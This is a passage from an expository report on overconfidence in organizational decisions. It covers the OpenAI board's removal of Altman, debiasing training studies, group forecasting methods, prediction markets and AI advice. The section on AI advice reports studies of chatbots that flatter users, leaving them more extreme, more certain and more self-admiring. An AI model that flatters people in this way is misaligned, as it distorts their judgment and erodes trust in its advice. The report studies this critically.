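The directors failed to foresee how the staff would react. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever later testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer the dismissal or to feel strongly about it. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the settlement, while D'Angelo kept his.

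OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It also concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The directors had expected that removing him would reduce the company's management problems, the firm found, and had not anticipated that it would destabilize the company.

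### Was the board overconfident?

The directors judged that they couldn't trust Altman and that they could remove him without wrecking the company. They were clearly wrong about the second. Sutskever's testimony and the WilmerHale review both suggest that they gave too little weight to the possibility of a revolt, which would be overprecision. But no director seems to have published a probability estimate from before the vote, so outsiders can't rule out that the directors knew the removal might fail and went ahead anyway.

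Secrecy probably made the mistake more likely. A few conversations with senior staff might have revealed how loyal employees were to Altman, but any of those people might have warned him. The directors may have understood this and accepted the risk of misjudging that loyalty. If so, they isolated themselves because they had so little power, and a more open process might only have led to an earlier defeat.

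Toner and McCauley defended the decision in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that companies like OpenAI can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. On this view, the board judged Altman correctly but lacked the power to enforce its judgment. The revolt doesn't refute this view, because employees had other reasons to support Altman. They were waiting for a chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. They may also have sincerely admired Altman without knowing what he had told the board.

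Another possibility is that the directors turned an ordinary management conflict into a crisis. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances were not the reason for Altman's dismissal, which makes the dismissal harder to present as an attempt to stop dangerous AI. However, the review was overseen by two directors who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary. Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the matter either, because the jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

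The evidence suggests that the directors had serious reasons to distrust Altman, but relied too much on secondhand information for some of those reasons and badly misjudged what would happen after they removed him. There is little evidence that their discussions polarized them, because showing that would require knowing how their views changed when they talked. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman. The board's membership may therefore have influenced the decision more than its discussions did.

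One dramatic failure also can't show how well lab boards usually judge their chief executives, since quieter disagreements seldom become public.

Altman's case exposes a weakness in the usual measures of power. He was a founder, but he didn't chair OpenAI's board, he wasn't its only executive, and he held no direct stake in the company. His power came from employees willing to leave with him and an investor willing to hire them.

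## Training and prompts that aim to correct overconfidence

Training can make people less overconfident, sometimes within minutes, but much of the improvement comes from making them more cautious about everything. That helps people who are too sure of themselves and can harm those who aren't. Psychologists use "debiasing" for any training, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment.

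The simplest methods act on one person at a time, by warning her, giving her feedback or asking her to argue against her own view. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a forecasting tournament, where an hour of training roughly halved overconfidence that was already small. There is much less evidence that any of these methods improves decisions.

### A two-minute warning

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman tested whether a short briefing could reduce overconfidence among the national security officials he surveyed. He randomly chose 689 officials to read it before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing, which took officials about two minutes, described how overconfident earlier participants had been and included a graph of how often they were right at each level of confidence. It also explained that nearly all of them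 would have scored better if they had been less certain every time.

People who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But readers still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250, and the briefing closed only about 40% of the gap between 0.291 and that score.

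Friedman attributed 91% of the gain to added caution. The officials' answers averaged 28 percentage points from 50% without the briefing and 23 points with it, equivalent to saying 73% instead of 78%. That change alone could produce nearly all of the improvement. Someone who is right 57% of the time scores about 0.289 by always saying 78% and about 0.271 by always saying 73% (lower is better), even though their knowledge is the same.

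Each official took only one survey, so Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted. Some may have followed the advice only while they remembered it. He suggested that organizations could still build such reminders into their routine procedures.

### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project tested training over a much longer period. It randomly assigned volunteers to train for an hour online or not at all, and to work alone or in teams. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed almost 500,000 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 volunteers made over three years.

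The training encouraged volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to use statistical models where they fit. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. In a short test, they stated how confident they were in their answers and then saw how accurate they had been.

| Volunteers | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence |
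|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, so most of the drop in overconfidence came from lower confidence. Overconfidence fell by about as much in teams, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

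The benefit did not fade over time. In each of the project's four seasons, which lasted about nine months each, trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers. In the last season, trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used, and the forecasts they marked as based on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than the rest. But the volunteers chose when to make such comparisons, and may have done so mostly when good ones were available.

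These volunteers were much less overconfident than Friedman's officials to begin with, so the training had less to correct. All of them, trained or not, also regularly saw their scores, so the training's effect was in addition to that of feedback. The training didn't eliminate the most extreme overconfidence. Forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, and trained volunteers were also right less often than they expected when they were nearly certain.

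### Repeated feedback

In calibration training, people usually answer many questions with stated probabilities, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and try again. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes the most intensive early example, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session, they received a graph of their calibration and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come after the first session.

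Seeing a whole pattern of errors at once may have helped. By contrast, the chief financial officers who barely widened their ranges after a wrong forecast saw only one result a year.

Brief training may slightly reduce overconfidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Comparing similar students, they found that less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of their app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. They called the result only a proof of concept.

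### More knowledge or more caution

A better Brier score can come from knowing more or from being less certain. To separate these causes, Stone and Opel asked 84 students who knew little about art history which of two periods each work of art came from. After 100 slides, some students received feedback on their calibration, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

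| Group | Hard slides: correct | Hard slides: overconfidence | Easy slides: correct | Easy slides: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

The feedback made students less overconfident but taught them almost nothing about art. The lecture taught them a lot about art but made them more overconfident on the easy slides. On the hard slides, the lecture improved Brier scores from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback improved them from 0.293 to 0.259. Only the lecture group improved significantly more than the students who received neither. Someone who has just become an expert on a subject may therefore be both more accurate and more in need of calibration training.

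The slight underconfidence on easy slides after feedback could be due to chance, but a study of professionals found clearer overcorrection. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) studied 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The course combined feedback with exercises such as the "equivalent bet," in which an analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less sure than she said and should lower her stated confidence.

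Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. Their ranges, which were meant to contain the true population 90% of the time, were much too narrow beforehand and much better afterward. The average improvement was more than one standard deviation. But on true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so.

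The course would have looked like a great success if Kelly and Mandel had asked only for ranges, and harmful if they had asked only true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mostly lowered the analysts' confidence, without making them better at telling when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but just taking a test twice would not obviously produce this pattern.

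Training people to be more cautious can improve one person's calibration and worsen another's. Suppose a course persuades everyone who says 90% to say 80% instead. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the part of the Brier score that penalizes miscalibration falls from 0.04 to 0.01. For someone who is right 95% of the time, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225. Such training would therefore be a mistake for people like the underconfident analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied.

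Moving every probability toward 50% would make a leader less certain that a new AI model is harmless, but it would also make a leader with good evidence of danger less certain of the danger, so it doesn't always lead to safer decisions. An organization should therefore check which way its people err before it trains them to be less confident.

### Games that teach people about bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports that early attempts to reduce biases through training had little success, so researchers turned to incentives and to changing how people see and make choices. Morewedge and colleagues tried training again, using two video games, and reported medium to large effects.

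In one game, *Missing*, the player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbor who has disappeared. Her choices reveal whether she shows the biases the game targets. These include confirmation bias (looking for and favoring evidence that supports what one already thinks), the "bias blind spot" (believing one is less biased than other people), and the habit of explaining behavior by personality when the situation was responsible. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player receives feedback on her choices and solves practice problems.

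None of these biases is overprecision, though the bias blind spot is close to overplacement. Confirmation bias can also increase overconfidence, since someone who looks only for supporting evidence will find her beliefs well supported. The game *Missing* and a training video about the same biases reduced them, but the game had a larger effect, both immediately and eight weeks later.

These results came from questionnaires and follow-up tests that players knew were about judgment. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a study of whether the game also affected a decision that nobody had connected with it. The participants were 290 graduate students at a French business school. The school offered all of them a session of *Missing*, and each solved a business case in a regular class before or after playing.

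In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race despite the risk of an expensive engine failure. The case is modeled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The likely rewards favor racing, and a first graph shows no clear link between cold weather and engine failures. The student must compare that graph with a second one, of races without failures, to see that the engine will almost certainly fail at that day's temperature.

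Of the students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't. The share who made the wrong choice was therefore 13 percentage points, or 19%, lower. (One version of the abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match the data.)

Sellier and colleagues did not randomly assign students to train early or late, so better decision-makers might have chosen earlier sessions. But the difference was larger among students who trained within three days of the case, who were probably more alike. In that group, 48.0% of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it.

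The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained between 43 and 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues point out that this wasn't significantly worse than among students who had trained more recently. But it also wasn't significantly better than among untrained students, since the difference was 9 points with a standard error of about 8.

The case also can't fully separate better reasoning from greater caution, because withdrawing was both correct and cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decision, whether they chose to race or withdraw. Their written explanations suggested that they had tested the arguments for racing less one-sidedly, which supports better reasoning as an explanation. A second case in which racing was the right choice would be a stronger test.

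### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

"Consider the opposite" is a prompt to think of reasons one's first judgment might be wrong. Suppose the head of a safety team is 90% sure that a new model will pass an evaluation. She writes down reasons it might fail, then decides whether 90% still seems right. The prompt is meant to counter people's habit of looking mainly for reasons that support an answer they have already chosen.

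In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to choose answers to general-knowledge questions and give reasons before saying how confident they were. People who wrote a reason against their answer became better calibrated, while those who wrote a reason for it did not. This fits Heath and Gonzalez's finding that people become more confident after building a case for their position.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The course that Kelly and Mandel studied adapted this method for one person, who makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, explains why and adjusts it.

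Premortems treat failure as a fact because this seems to help people think of explanations. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened than when it was uncertain, though the extra reasons may not be correct. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it, such as listing pros and cons. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

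Kelly and Mandel point out that a premortem may reduce people's confidence even if they are already well calibrated or underconfident. Almost anyone can think of some reason a good plan might fail.

Fewer studies have tested whether these prompts improve decisions, and the results are less encouraging. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), a review of research on social workers, found one study of "consider the opposite," which reported no effect on decisions. Kelly and Mandel write that there hasn't been much support for encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess.

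Organizations often adopt such methods before there is evidence that they work. After the American intelligence failures that preceded the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques," step-by-step procedures for reasoning about evidence, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Twenty years later, Kelly and Mandel wrote that few of the techniques meant to improve analysts' calibration had been rigorously tested.

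A premortem is probably most useful when somebody can check the reasons it produces. If the head of the safety team writes that the evaluation might be missing failures on longer tasks, her team can test longer tasks and learn whether her 90% estimate was too high. Without that follow-up, she can only lower her estimate by an amount that feels right.

### Whether the effects last and carry over

The main objection to debiasing training is that people may do better on a test soon after training and then go back to deciding as they did before. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training, or had measured "transfer," meaning better behavior on different problems in a realistic setting. Of 52 papers they examined, only 12 qualified:

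- Eleven of the 12 studied games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases.
- None followed people for more than 12 weeks.
- Only the racing study tested transfer.
- Only one measured overconfidence, and four weeks after training it found no lasting effect on any single bias.

Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They suspect that people often learn a trick for a particular kind of problem without changing their underlying habits, which the researchers trace to how the brain works and evolved. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018), a review of medical research, also named getting training to carry over to real life as a main challenge.

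In one of the 12 studies, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later, apparently just from practice with the tests. Without a comparison group, researchers who compare people only with their own earlier answers could mistake such practice for an effect of training.

The studies described above vary greatly in how long they followed people:

| Training | Comparison | Time of last test |
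|---|---|---|
| Friedman's briefing | Officials without a briefing | The same survey |
| Stone and Opel's feedback | Students without feedback | The same two-hour session |
| The Canadian analysts' course | Their own earlier answers | Usually within five days |
| *Missing*, tested with the racing case | Students who hadn't played yet | Up to 52 days later |
| Morewedge and colleagues' two games | People who watched a training video | 8 or 12 weeks later |
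| Good Judgment Project | Untrained volunteers | About nine months later |

Defenders of training can reasonably reply that the small number of retention studies doesn't show that training's effects fade. Most of the studies of training games that Korteling and colleagues reviewed found that biases were still lower weeks later. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) also rejects the view that people can't learn to decide better.

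Korteling and colleagues dismissed the racing result partly because only "about 19%" of the students had shown transfer. They misread the figure, which compares the shares of trained and untrained students who made the wrong choice and doesn't measure how many students the training helped.

The Good Judgment Project, which isn't among the 12 studies, provides the strongest counterevidence. It randomly assigned participants to training, measured overconfidence directly, and found that the benefit lasted for months on hundreds of questions that weren't part of the training.

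However, the project's volunteers kept doing the task they had trained for, stating probabilities that somebody would score. An executive who takes the same course may return to a job where nobody asks her for a probability, so nothing would prompt her to use what she learned. None of these studies tracked trained executives' own decisions, and Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2025), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, noted that researchers have paid less attention to reducing bias in organizations' decisions than to the harm it does. It would therefore be reasonable to expect an hour of training to improve the forecasts of people who keep making and scoring them, but not to change how a company's leaders make a rare and important decision.

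## Ways of organizing a group's judgment

A group can often judge better just by changing when its members state their views and how it combines them. The best-supported method, collecting everyone's estimates separately and averaging them, is also one of the easiest. Appointing a devil's advocate seems to help less than having someone who really disagrees, and a technique that intelligence agencies teach widely has shown little benefit in trials. Advice from AI has made people more accurate in some experiments and more overconfident in others.

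None of these procedures changes who holds power. A chief executive can run any of them and then ignore the result.

### Independent estimates and averaging

In the simplest procedure, each person writes down a numerical estimate and the main reasons for it before the meeting, and someone collects the answers before anybody speaks. The group then discusses why the answers differ. Afterward, everyone privately writes a final estimate, and the group averages these.

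Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a rival will release its next model in 12 months, and four directors guess 6, 9, 14 and 17 months. The guesses are off by 4 months on average, but their average, 11.5 months, is off by only half a month.

Now suppose all four have heard the same false rumor about delays at the rival, and it adds 6 months to every guess. They guess 12, 15, 20 and 23, and are off by 5.5 months on average. The average of their guesses is 17.5, which is also off by 5.5. Averaging doesn't reduce the error here because there are no low guesses to offset the high ones.

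More generally, if each of *n* people makes errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the standard deviation of the average's error is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging four people's estimates halves the typical error of a single estimate if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand people's estimates is no more accurate than averaging those of two people whose errors are independent. A group of four with that correlation would gain more from adding one person whose errors are independent of theirs than from adding ten more colleagues who read the same reports.

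The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 showed both the benefit and the limits of combining forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median is the middle answer, so one wild guess barely affects it. But the median did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. On AI progress, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, so combining their forecasts couldn't correct the error. A group that averages its members' estimates should therefore also compare the result with a projection of the current trend.

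Averaging can also make a group too cautious. In the earlier example of three directors with separate tests, the average would stay at 70%, although their combined evidence supports about 93%. Researchers in the Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving the average further from 50%. In a group whose members share most of their information, that correction would count the same evidence more than once.

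People's errors stay independent only if they write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. Students who saw each other's earlier answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their average answer did not become more accurate.

Seeing other people's answers can also help. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups' average answers improved when people saw the answers of a few peers and everyone was equally well connected. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group moved toward that answer whether or not it was good. A leadership team that reports to a single chief executive looks more like the second arrangement, so the chief executive has good reason to write down a number like everyone else and reveal it last.

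### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to keep the benefits of discussion without letting status or personality influence the result. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. It usually works like this:

1. A facilitator sends the same questions to several experts, who answer separately and anonymously.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the unusual ones.
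3. The experts revise their answers, still anonymously.
4. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the median and how far the experts still disagree.

In an early experiment with the Delphi method, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answers, so the experiment showed that the method produces agreement but not whether it makes estimates more accurate.

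Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. One explanation is that people who know little about a question tend to change their answers more than people who know a lot, so the median moves toward the better-informed answers.

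Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they may not show how well the method works for experts facing a new kind of risk. The method gives the facilitator a lot of influence, because she writes the questions and decides which reasons the participants see. If she works for an executive who wants a particular answer, anonymity won't help much.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

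A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred plan. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, that person also has to propose an alternative plan.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seem to be better than having no opposition. Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocates in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had improved groups' performance compared with relying on an expert's advice without built-in conflict.

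The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-playing can replace real disagreement. In one of her experiments with colleagues, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In another, published in 2001, groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. This was true whether the others knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know her view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) argues that people hope a devil's advocate will provide the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

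*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also reports a benefit from real dissent, in a German experiment where 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others didn't, and some had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option.

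Real dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile task, which split information about four job candidates among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, because they discussed more of the information, and more evenly. They did better still when one member favored the right candidate from the start.

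Disagreement looks less useful in existing teams. De Dreu and Weingart's analysis found that teams with more conflict about their work tended to perform worse. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) combined 78 articles on disagreement among managers about strategy, and rejected the conventional view that it leads to better decisions and results. But a 2012 analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues found a more favorable relationship between disagreement about work and performance in top management teams, and where such disagreement didn't become personal.

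These field studies can't easily separate cause from effect, because a company's failure can itself make its managers argue. The experiments avoid that problem, but their participants had no careers at stake and no old grudges. The evidence therefore supports encouraging disagreement about a particular decision more strongly than it supports choosing leaders who have different goals.

Written estimates can reveal real dissent, which a leader can't create by ordering it. If eight people put the chance of a serious failure at 5% and one puts it at 40%, the group can ask the dissenter to explain her estimate first. The group needs to appoint a devil's advocate only if everyone truly agrees.

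### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies have relied more on step-by-step procedures. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates, from −2 to 2, how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, then adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

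This method can rank a well-supported explanation below one with little support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A (2 each) and one strongly contradicts it (−2). For explanation B, three pieces are neutral, one weakly supports it and one weakly contradicts it (−1). B ranks first because the method counts only the evidence against each explanation.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a randomized trial of the technique with 50 British analysts. The analysts estimated the chance that a detained man belonged to each of the four tribes in his region. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. Assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct answers by Bayes' rule were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

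| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using the technique | 26 |
| Analysts using any approach they liked | 21 |
| All analysts, after adjusting each person's answers to add up to 100% | 15 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted answers | 9 |

The analysts who used the technique did slightly worse than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. They were much better at recognizing which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In both groups, the four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, on average 177% with the technique and 154% without it.

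Adjusting the answers with simple arithmetic and averaging them helped much more, removing 61% of the error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. But some of that gain came only from making the answers less extreme. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, because the average of many random answers settles near 25% for each tribe. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error even after the adjustment. The analysts' average was more accurate than that, so it also contained some knowledge.

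The puzzle was artificial and most of the analysts were new to the job, but other tests had similar results. Across six experiments, the technique had little or no overall benefit and may have done some harm. Other structured techniques may work better, but an organization shouldn't assume that one does just because it looks rigorous.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market lets people bet on what will happen. Suppose a share pays $1 if a product launches by June and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 40% can profit by selling, so she has a reason to reveal bad news that she might not mention in a meeting.

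Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a large private manufacturer. The prizes were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter, and Koch offered only recognition. Even so, the markets beat the companies' own experts:

| Company | What the market predicted | Squared error compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | 26% lower |
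| Google | Demand for its products | 27% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures | 8% to 9% lower |

The Ford result is based on only 78 forecasts, so it could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The experts at Google and Koch only chose the ranges or thresholds people would bet on, and may not have tried as hard as Ford's official forecasters.

Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about the company's own work. In markets on whether projects would finish on time, success was overpriced by about 24 percentage points, after adjusting for other pricing errors. Markets on events outside the company were slightly pessimistic. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success.

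The desire to impress management may explain some of the employees' optimism, but it can't explain all of it. After a day when Google's stock rose by 2%, outcomes that were good for the company were priced 3 to 4 points higher than usual, but the effect soon disappeared, which looks more like a change of mood than a strategy. New employees were also more optimistic. More experienced traders and those with better records tended to bet against the market's errors, and by the end of the two and a half years of data the optimism was essentially gone.

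A Koch manager started his company's prediction market partly to improve his colleagues' judgment, because "people are overconfident in their predictions." The market was well calibrated from the beginning, so we can't tell from its results whether it improved their judgment. It also covered almost only events outside the company, which employees had less reason to be hopeful about.

A greater difficulty is that leaders may not want the information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at companies other than Google in which senior managers asked to close or limit a market after it had predicted problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known disaster. A senior executive at Google responded differently. He admitted at a meeting that the company had failed for six quarters to fill an important job, and that employees had been betting heavily that it would stay unfilled.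 He joked about the "lack of brown-nosing" and changed the hiring plans, and the company filled the job that quarter.

Some questions don't suit a prediction market. Google avoided bets on the figures that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the prices would have been inside information. A market also can't usefully price the chance that a new AI model will cause a global catastrophe, since nobody expects to collect the winnings. A company could still use a market to predict whether a safety evaluation will finish on time, or whether the model will pass.

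### Advice from AI

An executive can now ask an AI model for a second opinion before she talks to anyone. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), about 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and predicted what it would be in a month. Some then discussed the question in small groups and revised their forecasts. The others consulted ChatGPT and weren't allowed to talk to each other.

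*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. Forecasts became less accurate in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the group that talked to colleagues. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

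The experiment covered one stock and one month, and the version of ChatGPT had no current market data. Everyone was forecasting the same share price, so if Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the same optimism might have looked like good judgment. Decimals in a forecast are also a weak measure of overconfidence, because people may have copied the chatbot's style. Nobody used both ChatGPT and discussion, so the experiment didn't test the researchers' advice to combine them.

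There is better evidence that language models make this kind of mistake. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models expected recent trends in individual stocks' returns to continue, although they tend to reverse. The models were too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow, like the finance chiefs'. Changing the prompt only modestly reduced the models' reliance on past trends, according to a summary of a talk by Green (*ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy, 2026).

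Flattery by AI assistants is a separate problem. In three experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence. Participants considered these chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones very biased, so a leader who picks the assistant that seems fairest to her may choose one that flatters her.

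But AI can also improve forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant to help with forecasting questions. Some used GPT-4 Turbo with good forecasting instructions, while others used a version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. These two groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who used a weaker model that offered no forecasts. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the assistant with good instructions improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

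AI models have since become good forecasters themselves. By October 2025 they were more accurate than the general public on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events. The best model's Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters still did better than individual AI systems in May 2026. In the site's spring tournament, a system built on a Claude model placed 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also placed 33rd among the 54 participants who answered most of the questions.

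A current model's forecast is therefore probably worth including in a group's average, especially if nobody in the group has a good forecasting record. But members may rely on it instead of making independent estimates. If nine executives ask the same model before writing down their numbers, they will share its mistakes, just as the four directors shared a rumor. Using different models may not solve this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It seems safer for people to write their own estimates first and then add the model's as one more.

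AI might also help by raising objections that junior people are afraid to raise. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 online groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI regularly questioned the majority's view. In another, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinions.

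When the AI raised its own objections, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior members' views, those members took part more but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Perhaps it is unpleasant to watch senior colleagues dismiss your idea because they think it came from a machine. The experiment measured how people felt about the discussion, not whether the groups made better decisions, so it can't show whether an AI objector works better than a human devil's advocate.

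## Outside checks and rules that constrain leaders

A structural remedy changes who decides, who can object, or what someone must show before a plan goes ahead. It can work even if the leader stays just as overconfident. The best evidence comes from rules that made companies appoint more outside directors. After one such law, overconfident American chief executives invested less and took fewer risks. But a later British reform had less effect than an earlier one, and outside directors can do harm when they can't easily get information about the company.

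Some governments and industries have gone further by adjusting forecasts based on the record of similar projects, letting engineers block a decision, or making companies get permission from a regulator. Most of the evidence for these rules comes from individual cases, so it is harder to tell how much good they do.

### Overconfident chief executives after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

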